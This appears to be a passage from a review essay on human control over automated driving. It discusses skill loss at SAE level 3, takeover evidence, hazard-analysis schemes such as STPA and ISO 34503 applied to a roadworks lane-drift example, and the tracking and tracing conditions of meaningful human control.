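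Knowledge-based behaviour was harder to list, because it covers everything that the other two lists leave out. Heikoop and colleagues reasoned that advanced driving courses prepare people for unfamiliar situations. There was no standard list of what these courses teach, so they compiled one from two documents on driver training in Europe and used other sources to break broad topics into specific behaviours. The resulting list has 65 behaviours, including recovering from a skid and working out what other drivers are about to do.

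| SAE level | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 127 to 114 | 255 to 250 | 65 to 81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 114 to 43 | 250 to 66 (69 after an accident) | 81 to 34 ?! |
| 4 | 40 to 0 ? | 51 to 29 ? | 0 to ?! |
| 5 | 39 to 0 ? | 29 to 0 ? | 0 ? |

The question marks are from Heikoop and colleagues' original grid and indicate unknown situations or definitions. An exclamation mark means that the driver's skills and rules may have deteriorated through lack of use, so the driver would need more knowledge-based behaviour. A bold line in the original grid separates level 3 from level 4. Up to and including level 3, the driver is the fallback and may at any time need everything in the level 0 row.

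For level 1, Heikoop and colleagues found only two somewhat relevant works on automation and driving skill in general, and one on rules, so they listed eight assistance systems then on sale and judged what each one takes over. Automatic emergency braking takes over one skill, the emergency stop. Adaptive cruise control takes over several, such as braking smoothly behind another car, along with the rules on speed limits and following distance. The maximum number of rules is one higher than at level 0, presumably because they count the SAE definition as an extra rule for the driver.

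The number of knowledge-based behaviours rises by as many as 16. The driver now has to cooperate with the system, understand who is responsible for which task, and judge when it is safe to do something else. For level 2, Heikoop and colleagues used the largest change from the baseline that they had found at level 1.

At level 3, the number of skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours a driver needs depends on the operational design domain. If the automation works only in motorway traffic jams, the driver may still need everything a level 2 driver needs. If it could drive almost anywhere, the driver would need only 43 skills, such as checking the oil, lights and tyre tread before leaving, and 66 rules on matters like registration and loading, plus three more after an accident. The 34 remaining knowledge-based behaviours concern the particular car and the driver's understanding of their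 own behaviour. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only in slow motorway traffic, so its owners were near the top of each range. The low figures apply to a much more capable car than either BMW or Mercedes sold.

Heikoop and colleagues say that most of the numbers above level 3 are based on speculation and debate. The owner of a level 4 car might still have to check the tyres, but perhaps nobody will own such a car. They also wonder whether a fully automated car will handle the rule against littering. Part of this is now settled, because robotaxi passengers don't check the tyres. Presumably an employee of the operator does, in which case someone else needs the skill and the zero in the table is correct only for the passenger.

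### The mismatch at level 3

The most important result is that a level 3 driver may suddenly have to do more than they routinely do. In the extreme case, they use 43 skills on an ordinary trip but may need all 128 after a request to intervene, including 85 they no longer practise.

Heikoop and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they don't use, even though automation leaves them with the hardest situations. In Rasmussen's terms, a lane change in heavy traffic used to be a skill, but after a few years of automated driving it becomes a problem the driver has to think through within seconds. Practice would prevent this, but regular manual driving removes much of the reason to buy the automation. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that the fallback role "appears to be misplaced". They suggest that designers,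 or possibly control-room operators, are better candidates than drivers for meeting the tracing condition.

Heikoop and colleagues also object to the order in which automation takes over tasks. They would prefer to start with tasks that people do badly, such as parallel parking, though they concede that tasks that are difficult for drivers also tend to be difficult for engineers to automate. Levels 1 and 2 instead relieve drivers of braking, accelerating and steering, which most people do well, and leave them with the harder tasks.

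### The "driver-induced" category

McKnight and Adams divided behaviour on the road into basic control, general driving and responses to particular situations. They then split the last group by whether the situation arises from traffic, the roadway, the environment or the car. Heikoop and colleagues used these four headings for their knowledge-based behaviours and found that a large share, such as resting every two hours at night and avoiding road rage, depended on the driver instead. They therefore added a fifth heading, "driver-induced behaviour". It has 20 entries in their appendix, compared with 16 for the car, 11 for the roadway, 10 for traffic and 7 for the environment.

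Heikoop and colleagues take the missing category as a sign that research still overlooks or underestimates the human component. This seems a little unfair to McKnight and Adams, who included the driver in their system and listed fatigue among the features a driver has to respond to. In a footnote, they defended the idea that drivers create situations for themselves. They also had a separate heading for behaviour before a trip, where getting enough sleep for a night drive would fit. Heikoop and colleagues adopted only the four situational headings, so part of the gap they found comes from their selection.

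Adding the fifth heading, for driver-induced behaviours, barely changed the total. *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018), an earlier conference version, had counted 64 knowledge-based behaviours under four headings. Most of the driver-induced entries must therefore have been in that list already, unless the group replaced much of it between versions. The new heading is still useful because it covers much of what remains for the driver at level 3, such as getting enough sleep, even if better sensors can take over watching for distant hazards.

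### How much the numbers can support

The totals depend heavily on how finely Heikoop and colleagues divided each topic. Their appendix has seven separate entries for steering techniques, including "pull steering" and "palming", but only one for knowing how to drive in winter. A single web page on night driving, from the National Safety Council in the United States, is the listed source for 15 of the 64 entries. Had they come across an equally detailed page about fog, the baseline might well have been higher. (The text gives 65 behaviours, not 64. One entry covers recovery from both understeer and oversteer, which may explain the difference.)

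The three lists also match Rasmussen's definitions poorly. Checking the oil is listed as a skill, but it takes conscious attention. Driving on the correct side of the road is a rule in the Vienna Convention, yet most drivers follow it without thinking. Knowledge-based behaviour fits worst, because a response learned on a course is no longer improvised for an unfamiliar situation. It is also odd to credit newly licensed drivers with the contents of advanced courses that most of them haven't taken. Heikoop and colleagues counted something closer to three kinds of training material than to three kinds of behaviour.

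Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that they give every behaviour the same weight, so an emergency stop counts for as much as a look at the tyres. Added together, the three columns give 447 behaviours that a driver needs at level 0 and 445 at level 2, which would suggest that partial automation hardly matters. They recommend adding weights in future work. McKnight and Adams had already obtained rankings of how critical each of their behaviours was, but Heikoop and colleagues adopted only their headings. The rankings rest on judgments about American drivers in 1970 and would need updating, but the procedure could be repeated with European examiners at fairly modest cost.

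Only the three cells for level 0 come directly from documents. The other 15 depend on the group's judgment, and some of those judgments are questionable. The figure of 127 skills at level 1 apparently comes from automatic emergency braking, which the SAE standard places at level 0. The table has the same figure, 114, for level 2 and for the most extensive level 1 system, and the paper doesn't explain why. A level 2 system should relieve the driver of more, because it handles both steering and speed, while a level 1 system handles only one of them. Heikoop and Hagenzieker called quantifying knowledge-based behaviour at level 3 "guesswork" in 2018, and a year later the larger group called it arbitrary.

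Nobody checked the numbers with drivers, which Heikoop and colleagues list as a limitation, so the table doesn't show how well people perform the tasks they have left. The argument about level 3 follows from the SAE definition, which keeps the person as the fallback, and from the assumption that people lose skills they don't use, so it doesn't need the numbers. Evidence about real drivers is still needed to determine whether the argument is correct.

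### Supervision

Researchers were worried about using drivers as supervisors long before 2019. *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 12 researchers in the field. Neville Stanton said that decades of research had shown people to be poor at tasks that need sustained attention. He preferred automation that stays in the background and intervenes when a driver makes a mistake, so that the driver doesn't have to watch it. Thierry Bellet discussed an American programme on automated highways from the 1990s. He pointed out that if drivers have to take back control in critical situations, cars must drive more slowly and further apart to give them time to understand what is happening. The road would then carry fewer cars than it does with manual driving.

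In their paper on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues describe how supervision fails. A driver who only monitors has too little to do, loses track of the situation and becomes inattentive, then reacts late or incoherently when something happens. They stress that this inattention isn't purely a choice. If they are right, telling drivers to keep watching the road, as Tesla does, can help only to a limited extent.

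The middle levels remain difficult. *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* (van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen, 2025) describes the interplay between drivers and automated systems as increasingly complex. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, in which Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took professional driving assessors onto congested Dutch roads in November 2024. The assessors train the people who conduct driving tests, and all of them drove more than 20,000 km a year.

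Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, behind a partition with a screen that showed the road ahead. A professional driver in front, whom the assessor couldn't see, drove the car as a level 3 system would in a traffic jam. The experimenter used a concealed keyboard to trigger takeover requests, and the assessors said aloud what they were thinking. Ten people took part, and eight recordings were usable.

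The assessors were free to look away from the road, but with few exceptions they kept watching it. They checked their mirrors while the system was on and looked all round the car when it issued a takeover request. They also wanted to know the reason for the request, and some were confused when they could see none. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work". On 43 occasions they took over without a request, often because the car was leaving a large gap and they thought this would annoy other drivers.

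These results fit the 2019 prediction that automation gives drivers new tasks, since drivers of manual cars don't have to work out the reason for a request or check which mode the car is in. The results also fit the upper end of the level 3 range, where the driver needs as much as at level 2. Bazilinskyy and colleagues say the assessors treated the level 3 system much like a level 2 system.

We should not expect the same from ordinary drivers. Assessors watch the road for a living, as one of them pointed out, and having to talk about their driving probably kept them more alert. The sessions averaged a little over an hour, too short to show what happens after months of uneventful trips. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a 2024 road study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues in which people new to level 2 automation spent more time on other activities as they got used to it, and felt less uncomfortable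 about not watching it closely. Heikoop and colleagues feared this pattern in 2019, and it is a better guide to how most people will behave than the assessors' sessions.

### Taking over

The evidence on how well drivers take back control from automation is mixed. They usually respond to a request, and they can get better at it with practice. In studies reviewed by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers took over faster on real roads than in simulators, and they became faster after several rides. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device, and when the car added a sound or vibration to a visual warning. They found no consistent effect of age.

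However, a driver can press a button or grab the wheel before being ready to drive. Pipkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that drivers' visual attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of normal manual driving. Under the SAE standard, a level 3 car should keep driving for at least several seconds after a takeover request, so a driver could meet every requirement and still start steering before their attention has recovered. A 2025 road study by Kim and colleagues found that drivers could also be confused about the car's mode after a transition from level 3.

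The assessor study adds little on this point because nobody could observe how well its participants would have steered or braked after taking over. They experienced 34 urgent requests in total, but they took over by pressing two buttons on a wheel that only copied the movements of the real one, while the hidden driver controlled the car.

The 2019 paper was right that a level 3 driver isn't immediately equivalent to a manual driver, but it went too far in suggesting that taking back control after a long period of automation "may be futile". Whether a takeover succeeds seems to depend on how much time the driver has and what they were doing beforehand. Counting skills doesn't account for either factor.

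### Skill loss and training

The prediction about skill loss is the basis for the exclamation marks in the table and for much of the case against using the driver as a fallback, but it remains open, since none of the recent road studies described here measured skill loss. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, including Heikoop, still treat it as a question for future research and suggest that drivers may need periodic practice to stay competent.

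Slow attention and lost skill are easy to confuse because both can cause a bad takeover. A driver who has been reading emails may brake late even on the first day they own the car. Lost skill would appear as worse manual driving after months of automated use, even when the driver is fully alert. Testing for it would require following drivers over a long period and comparing them with similar people who drove manually throughout.

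Examiners also disagree about whether training is the answer. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a 2020 focus group of 11 Dutch driver examiners, who complained that nobody takes responsibility for ensuring that buyers understand their cars' assistance systems. They didn't want monitoring to become a key task for drivers or a part of driver training, because monitoring requires extensive practice and personal characteristics that not everyone has. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, by contrast, propose that candidates show on a driving test that they can supervise the system, look for the reason behind a request and take over in good time.

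A Dutch driving test lasts about half an hour, so an examiner could watch a candidate supervise the automation for only a few minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues recognise that this is too short to test sustained attention and would leave that task to driving lessons. But a few lessons can't reproduce months of uneventful automated driving either. Long-term data on level 3 will be slow to arrive now that BMW and Mercedes have gone back to level 2, and by mid-October 2026 the pilot fleet in Beijing had driven only about as far as ten private cars do in a year.

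## Other ways of dividing the same system

The Delft taxonomy divides the road automation system into people and things, such as drivers, cameras and junctions. Standards bodies and safety engineers have divided the same system differently to answer other questions. One example helps to compare their schemes. A driver is supervising a level 2 car on a motorway in the rain. The lane markings at roadworks are worn, and water on the road makes them harder for the camera to detect. The lane-centring feature, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, can no longer follow the markings, and the car drifts towards the barrier.

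### Roles in the SAE standard

The ISO/SAE standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* divides driving by role among the user, the driving automation and the other vehicle systems, so manufacturers, regulators and courts can agree on who has which task. It assigns a level to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 on the exit road. For driverless fleets, it adds a "dispatching entity", which checks that a vehicle is ready for the road and switches its automation on.

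At the roadworks, the driver's role is to supervise the feature and step in. It is less clear whether the automation failed. ISO and SAE define a system failure as a malfunction that stops the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. They exclude brief lapses by level 1 and 2 features caused by "inherent design limitations". A broken camera would be a failure, but a working camera that briefly can't detect a worn line probably wouldn't be. On this reading, the automation did not fail, and correcting the drift was the driver's task.

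The levels allocate tasks reasonably, but they don't show whether the driver had any warning that the feature was about to lose the markings. They give no role to the highway authority or the engineers who chose the camera. They also don't specify where or when a feature works. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) point out in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* that one level 4 car may be able to drive at night while another can't.

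### Operational design domains

Manufacturers describe where a feature works by specifying its operational design domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, gives them a common vocabulary with three top categories. Scenery covers lanes, signs, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car itself.

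The standard is far more detailed than the Delft list on the environment. ISO gives rainfall, snowfall, wind and air temperature separate entries, while Calvert and Mecacci have a single entry for weather and other external conditions. The Delft list also includes connectivity under the vehicle, while the standard includes it under the environment. Both choices make sense, because connectivity depends on the car's radio receiver as well as the coverage where it is driving.

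Developers use these descriptions to write test scenarios and safety cases. The format lets them include or exclude a condition, or make it depend on another, so a manufacturer could allow roadworks in dry weather but not in rain. Betz and colleagues found the ISO version too detailed for comparing products and proposed a short code with six fields. Their code distinguishes motorways with and without construction sites, and wet roads from dry ones. It would not show worn markings, because they assume that a system cleared for a type of road can handle whatever markings usually occur on it.

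None of the three categories in ISO 34503 covers the person in the driver's seat, which is the standard's main omission for anyone interested in human control. The standard also leaves out requirements for monitoring the conditions, so a manufacturer can exclude worn markings from the domain without specifying whether the car or the driver has to notice them. ISO describes the standard as mainly applicable to levels 3 and 4, though level 2 drivers probably have the greatest need to know a feature's limits, since they have to compensate for them immediately.

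### Control structures in hazard analysis

Some safety engineers divide a system by who sends commands and who returns feedback. They draw on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory, which treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control, whether or not any part breaks. In the method based on this theory, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an analyst first draws a control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards.

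*AV-PsySafe*, by Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, divides the system into three levels, with the driver at the top, the automation's controller in the middle and the vehicle at the bottom. The driver sends the controller goals and requests, such as a request to take over, and the controller sends steering and braking commands to the vehicle. Sensors send information back to the controller, which gives the driver warnings and information about its own state. In the diagram, the driver's box contains what the driver perceives, understands and expects to happen next, along with beliefs about what the car is doing. The diagram was meant for finding causes of stress and lost trust, but it would also work for finding causes of crashes.

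The analyst then considers four ways each command could cause harm: it could be missing, come when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. At the roadworks, the controller doesn't send a steering correction that the car needs, and the driver doesn't supply one either.

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a generic lane-centring system. They analysed three commands from the system's control module (adjust the car's position in the lane, engage and disengage) and three from the driver (switch the system on, switch it off and resume steering). They found 48 ways in which these commands could be unsafe and 1,005 factors that could make them so.

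One of the 48 resembles the roadworks case. Becker and colleagues assumed that a level 2 system switches itself off when it detects that the driver isn't paying attention. If it does so while the driver is still looking away, nobody is steering. The companion volume, NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018), lists the opposite malfunction, in which the system stays on despite an inattentive driver, as not hazardous so long as its alerts work. Switching off is meant to keep the driver in charge, but here it may be more dangerous than staying on.

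The analysis explains much less about why a driver might not take over. Only three of the 48 unsafe commands concern resuming steering, and only 55 of the causal factors relate to it, compared with 656 for adjusting the car's position. Most of the factors are things like moisture, vibration and electrical interference. This is understandable in a study of electronic systems, but a control structure can therefore include the driver without explaining much about the driver's behaviour.

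A control structure can also extend far beyond the car. *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2023) presents one for the whole of Australia, building on the structure for one state in *Who is in control of road safety?* (2016). The national structure was drafted in three workshops and then checked by ten experts. It has one side for designing and building technology and another for operating it, each with five levels from parliament down. Laws, standards and funding pass down the levels, and crash reports, research and complaints pass up.

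They then looked for commands and feedback that should exist but don't. One gap matches the roadworks case almost exactly. If a manufacturer finds during testing that its computer vision is less reliable on certain roads or in certain weather, no process requires it to tell governments, retailers or buyers. The researchers suggest two measures that an analysis of the car alone would miss: governments could put up signs where the technology is known to be unreliable, and retailers could brief new owners.

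Which components a diagram includes depends on who draws it and where they set the system's boundary. Yang, Di and colleagues, who propose STPA for level 3 and 4 vehicles, call finding an appropriate control structure a key challenge of the method. Sirgabsou and colleagues place the road, its signs and all other traffic outside the system, so their diagram has no box for whoever maintains the lane markings. The Australian diagram includes road authorities but does not show what the camera detected.

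### Monkhouse's model and the attentive driver

Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, wanted a simpler model than the control structure in the lane-centring study, which they note has 26 elements. Their model extends an older one from MISRA, a British consortium on vehicle software, in which the driver controls the car. They replace the driver with Michon's three levels of driving, and a person or a machine can act at each level. The person and the machine each sense the surroundings, form an internal picture of them, and correct it when it doesn't match what they sense next. A hazard can arise when the two pictures differ.

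For each driving task, Monkhouse and colleagues record who does it, who monitors it, and who could recognise danger and act. When lane centring is on, the car steers, the car and the driver both monitor the steering, and the driver is responsible for safety.

Monkhouse and colleagues' main argument concerns "controllability", a term from ISO 26262, the standard on faults in vehicle electronics. Under the standard, an analyst rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation occurs, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. If drivers can easily control a fault, the hazard gets a lower rating and the manufacturer can meet less demanding requirements. Monkhouse and colleagues argue that the lower rating assumes a driver who is actively controlling the car and aware of the situation, an assumption that suited the electronics of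 the 1990s. Automation can make drivers less aware, so a manufacturer may be relying on drivers to react in time when its product has made them less able to.

The ratings by Becker and colleagues show how much this assumption matters. They rated five hazards on a scale from A to D, where D demands the strictest engineering. For a level 2 system whose design keeps the driver engaged, they rated four hazards B and one D, but they rated all five D for a level 2 system whose design doesn't. They treated driver inattention as foreseeable misuse, so an analyst can drop the assumption of an attentive driver and still follow ISO 26262. But they note that the standard gives no clear guidance on controllability for automated vehicles. The argument therefore applies most strongly to analysts who assume an attentive driver by default.

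Monkhouse and colleagues also found that an existing list of driving tasks lacked two that automation creates, which they call "Use Automation Appropriately" and "Monitor Automation". In one case they discuss, fog or falling snow hides other vehicles and lane markings from a level 2 system, and the driver has to realise that the system has lost some of its capability. At the roadworks, the driver could have switched lane centring off beforehand (Use Automation Appropriately) or noticed the drift and corrected it (Monitor Automation). Both tasks require knowledge of the particular car. For example, Audi sold traffic jam assistance on the Q7 and the Q2, but only the Q7's version could follow a queue around a stranded vehicle.

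(Their own traffic jam example shows how easily the roles get confused. They call it level 3 but say the driver must stay vigilant, which under the SAE definitions would make it level 2.)

The model doesn't include designers or highway authorities. It also doesn't represent time, as Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether two seconds of drifting leaves the driver enough time to react. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) added a full hazard analysis method and tried it on several features, one of them with engineers from the self-driving company Oxbotica. Monkhouse regards the result as a proof of concept that still needs testing in product development.

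### Driver-environment-vehicle loops

All of these schemes are for desk analysis, whereas *DEV*, a three-part framework by researchers at the University of Liège, is meant to run in the car during a trip. It divides the system by what the car would have to estimate to decide how much automation to use.

Driver involvement is the share of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. It falls with drowsiness or distraction, and also when a wide-awake driver can't be bothered. Environment complexity is the share of those resources that the situation would demand. Vehicle engagement is the share of full automation that the car can currently provide, given its features and their operational design domains. Each is a number from 0 to 1. For a fixed level of complexity, the framework combines the other two into a cumulative deficit:

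cumulative deficit = (1 − vehicle engagement) + (1 − driver involvement) − 1

This simplifies to 1 minus the sum of driver involvement and vehicle engagement. A negative deficit means the driver and the car together have more than enough resources for the whole driving task, and a positive one means they have too few. If driver involvement is 0.7 and vehicle engagement is 0.5 before the roadworks, the deficit is −0.2. If the car then loses lane centring and its engagement falls to 0.2, the deficit rises to 0.1. By then the car should already have acted, for example by starting a safety stop.

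Nobody can calculate these numbers reliably yet. The Liège researchers say that how to compute environment complexity is an open question that research has largely overlooked. The formula also treats complexity as constant, as a first simplification, although rain and roadworks change it.

Adding the two numbers together also ignores overlap between what the driver and the car can do. A driver at 0.5 and a car at 0.5 add up to just enough, but they can manage the task only if each covers what the other can't. If both can follow clear markings and neither can cope with worn ones, half of the task is left uncovered. The researchers state that the formula assumes perfect cooperation between driver and car, which is a large assumption for a framework intended to bring about that cooperation.

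The loop also leaves out the engineers who would choose its thresholds. When a car adjusts its automation according to its estimate of the driver, those thresholds help determine how much of the driving that person does. The engineers would therefore matter at least as much to an assessment of human control as the driver's involvement on a given day.

### The roadworks under each scheme

The table classifies the same event under all the schemes, including the Delft one.

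| Scheme | Worn markings at roadworks | Rain | Driver | Question about human control it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft components | Infrastructure, with no clear entry for markings | Environment | State, perception and decision-making | Which parts contributed, and who is behind them? |
| SAE roles | Condition of use | Condition of use | Supervises and steps in | Whose task was it to correct the drift? |
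| ISO 34503 | Scenery: lanes and temporary structures | Environmental conditions: rainfall | No entry | Did the manufacturer design the feature for this place and weather? |
| Control structure of the car (Sirgabsou and colleagues) | Outside the system, detected by sensors | Outside the system | Highest controller | Which command or feedback was missing? |
| Control structure of the country | Operating environment | Operating environment | Road user, at the lowest level | Who could have warned the driver or repaired the road? |
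| Shared-control model (Monkhouse and colleagues) | Physical environment | Physical environment | Shares the monitoring of steering | Did the driver understand the feature well enough to step in? |
| *DEV* | Higher complexity, lower vehicle engagement | Higher complexity, lower vehicle engagement | Involvement | Did the driver and the car have enough capacity between them? |

The driver is accurately placed at the top of the smaller control structure, because the driver can overrule the car, and at the bottom of the larger one, because the driver is bound by the decisions of manufacturers, road authorities and legislators. An assessor who used only the smaller structure would probably not investigate beyond the driver, while one who used only the larger might never check whether the driver was looking at the road.

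Some of the schemes work well together. If the operational design domain excluded worn markings, an assessor next has to find out who knew that, and can use the national control structure to see where the information should have gone. The SAE roles help an assessor establish what the driver had agreed to do, and Monkhouse's model helps in judging whether a person could do it. But the categories don't translate directly. An assessor who moves from ISO 34503 to the Delft list has to reclassify connectivity, and the smaller control structure, unlike either of these, leaves out the road.

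### Do component lists miss interactions?

Systems theorists have a general objection to lists of parts. In Sirgabsou and colleagues' summary of the theory behind STPA, accidents arise from interactions among components, and a component failure leads to an accident when the system doesn't handle it adequately. The roadworks case could easily involve no failure. The markings are worn but still visible to a person, the camera works as its maker intended, the rain is ordinary, and the driver glances at a mirror at the wrong moment. The Arizona crash and the 2016 Florida crash were similar.

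The lane-centring study offers some support for the objection. Becker and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. In the first, they took a list of 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking, and considered how each could go wrong. This gave 153 malfunctions and five hazards for the vehicle as a whole. The control structure led them to a sixth hazard, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. A list of the system's functions would miss this because every function may be working. In the second method, they went through the subsystems and components and found 53 ways they could fail and 211 faults that could cause these failures.

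Interactions occur between components, so analysing them still requires a list of what those components are. A control structure with no box for the highway authority can't show that the authority never received a warning. STPA also depends on an inventory, because Becker and colleagues found their 1,005 causal factors by going through the components and connections in their diagram. A list can also be a starting point for finding combinations, as it was for McKnight and Adams in 1970.

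This reply seems right, but a list gives only the possible interactions. The Delft taxonomy has 13 components if weather counts as one, which makes 78 pairs, and an assessor could go through them in an afternoon. However, the drift at the roadworks involves the markings, the rain, the camera, the software and the driver, and no single pair explains it. To find it, the assessor needs some idea of what passes from one part to the next, which the Delft list doesn't include.

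### Evidence comparing the schemes

Very little evidence shows which division works best. The lane-centring study comes closest, because one team applied three methods to one system, but its totals aren't directly comparable. A causal factor in STPA can be as specific as interference on one connection, so 1,005 causal factors don't give five times as much insight as 211 faults. The same analysts also used all three methods, so what they learned from one may have influenced the others. After some discussion, they merged the sixth hazard into one that the list of functions had already produced, the improper transition of control between driver and system. The control structure made that hazard more explicit.

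The study also compares only methods of hazard analysis. It doesn't test the SAE roles, ISO 34503, *DEV* or the Delft taxonomy, and the evidence for each is mostly worked examples by the people who proposed it. A fair test would give several teams the same crash files and one scheme each, then compare which causes and which people they identified. Nobody appears to have done this. For now, the lane-centring results support adding a control structure to a list of parts more than they support giving up the list.

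## From components to the conditions of control

A list of parts, even with the commands and feedback that pass between them, describes only what makes a car move as it does, while tracking and tracing concern people's reasons and understanding. Calvert and Mecacci connect the two by splitting tracking and tracing into smaller conditions that an engineer could look for in a particular car or driver.

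### Whose reasons, and which ones

Tracking splits into agents and reasons. The agents range from the driver to society as a whole. Calvert and Mecacci sort them by whether they are inside or outside the system, and by how directly their intentions influence the car while it is moving. The reasons also vary in how directly they influence the car. A driver who wants to leave the motorway has a tactical reason to change lanes. Regulations, and the moral values they usually come from, influence any particular manoeuvre much less directly.

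An assessor needs both halves because one person usually has several reasons at once. A driver may want to arrive on time and to keep well clear of cyclists. A car that squeezes past a cyclist responds to the first wish but not the second, so asking only whether the car does what the driver wants makes little sense.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio require the system's behaviour to vary with human reasons, so one wide pass around a cyclist is little evidence that a car tracks the driver's wish to keep clear. A car that tracks this wish will also move further over when the cyclist rides further into the road, and wait behind when there is no room to pass.

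### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Intentions to brake or steer are at the near end, followed by manoeuvres, then plans such as driving home, and finally values and norms. A reason's position depends on time and complexity. The intention to brake comes just before the braking and has no simpler parts, while the plan to drive home covers the whole trip and includes many turns and changes of speed. Only the order matters, so if someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

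The near end of the scale comes from Michon's three levels of driving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think his model demands too little when used as a definition of control. Under this definition, a person could count as being in control merely because the car follows their general plan, even if they don't understand how it does so, and software could count as a controller too.

They take the rest from the philosophy of action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering a flat with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the cinema tonight, which involves no action yet. Intentions can therefore be closer to or further from an action. Anscombe also held that intentions mainly make sense of what people do, rather than cause it. On this view, a legislator's reasons can explain why an automated car stopped, even though the legislator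 never touched the brakes. Michael Bratman added that intentions about the future usually belong to larger plans, which people use to coordinate with others and don't readily reconsider. Joseph Raz treated rules and norms as reasons too, since they coordinate plans in much the same way.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to the 2016 Florida crash. The Tesla responded to the driver's proximal reasons, because it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake. It did not respond to his more distal intention to arrive safely, since it failed to detect the trailer and had no way to slow down and stop once he had ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can increase human control if it responds better to people's reasons. That seems right for tracking, though a more capable car may be harder for its driver to understand, which would weaken tracing.

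Some evidence about the scale comes from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons, such as fairness, comfort and compliance with rules. Moral reasons mostly belonged to distant agents such as policymakers, while tactical and operational reasons mostly belonged to road users and people in the car. Suryana and colleagues regard this as empirical grounding for the scale. However, they coded the interviews with the scale's levels and assigned those levels partly by the role of the person whose reason it was, so some of the match between levels and agents follows from the method.

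The exceptions are more informative. Designers appeared at every level, and efficiency could be strategic (choosing a route) or tactical (not hesitating in traffic). A white paper on the website of SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, adds designers and policymakers to the proximity diagram. One of its examples is an update that makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low top speed and more distance from other vehicles. The update's designers may be far from the road, but their decision affects every movement the vehicle makes. An assessor should probably place each reason on the scale separately instead of giving each agent a fixed position.

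### Knowledge, capacity and moral awareness

Calvert and Mecacci split tracing into "knowledge and capacity" and "moral awareness". Knowledge comes from training and experience. Training can be formal, like driving lessons, or informal, like reading the car's manual. Experience can be active or passive, and regular or irregular. Someone who has spent a year in a car that steers itself may have plenty of passive experience but very little active experience. Capacity depends on the type of task, for which they again use Michon's levels. A person who has been reading emails for an hour can still choose a different destination, but may be unable to steer around an obstacle two seconds later.

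Moral awareness also has two parts. The person must know generally accepted values, and must understand and accept their own moral and legal responsibility for what the system does. A driver who knows it is wrong to endanger cyclists, but believes only the manufacturer is responsible while the automation is on, has only the first part.

This breakdown suits drivers much better than anyone else. Calvert and Mecacci say that a designer can meet the tracing condition, but driving lessons and Michon's tasks are of little use for assessing one. For an engineer, experience might be replaced by access to test results and crash reports, and capacity by the authority to delay a release. Without such entries, an assessor of a robotaxi could end up testing the passenger instead of the engineers.

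Santoni de Sio and colleagues also leave open whether the people who meet the tracing condition must be the people whose reasons the car tracks. A robotaxi could therefore follow a city's traffic policy while the only people who understand the vehicle work for its manufacturer.

### Attaching components to the conditions

The 2022 synthesis by Santoni de Sio and colleagues includes a relational diagram for tracking by Calvert and Mecacci, who used the components to turn the philosophical condition into technical and cognitive connections. These connections matter when, for example, a driver wants to keep clear of cyclists. In an automated car, that wish first has to reach the software, either through a setting for passing distance or because designers anticipated it. The chain through sensors, software and steering is then similar to the one at a red light, except that the software also has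 to predict where the cyclist will go.

Suryana states in the Delft dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026) that tracking must operate across all these components, from perception to control. If a camera mistakes the cyclist for a signpost, the driver's setting makes no difference.

The table applies the sub-conditions to this example. The last column shows how Calvert and Mecacci handled each one in their mathematical model of a car overtaking a cyclist.

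| Sub-condition | Cyclist example | Components that must work | Treatment in the 2020 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: operational reason | Steer away from the cyclist | Steering wheel or automation | Assumed to be met |
| Tracking: tactical reason | Pass only when there is enough room | Perception sensors, automation | Equation with assumed values |
| Tracking: strategic reason | Finish the trip quickly | Driver's goals, speedometer, automation | Equation with assumed values |
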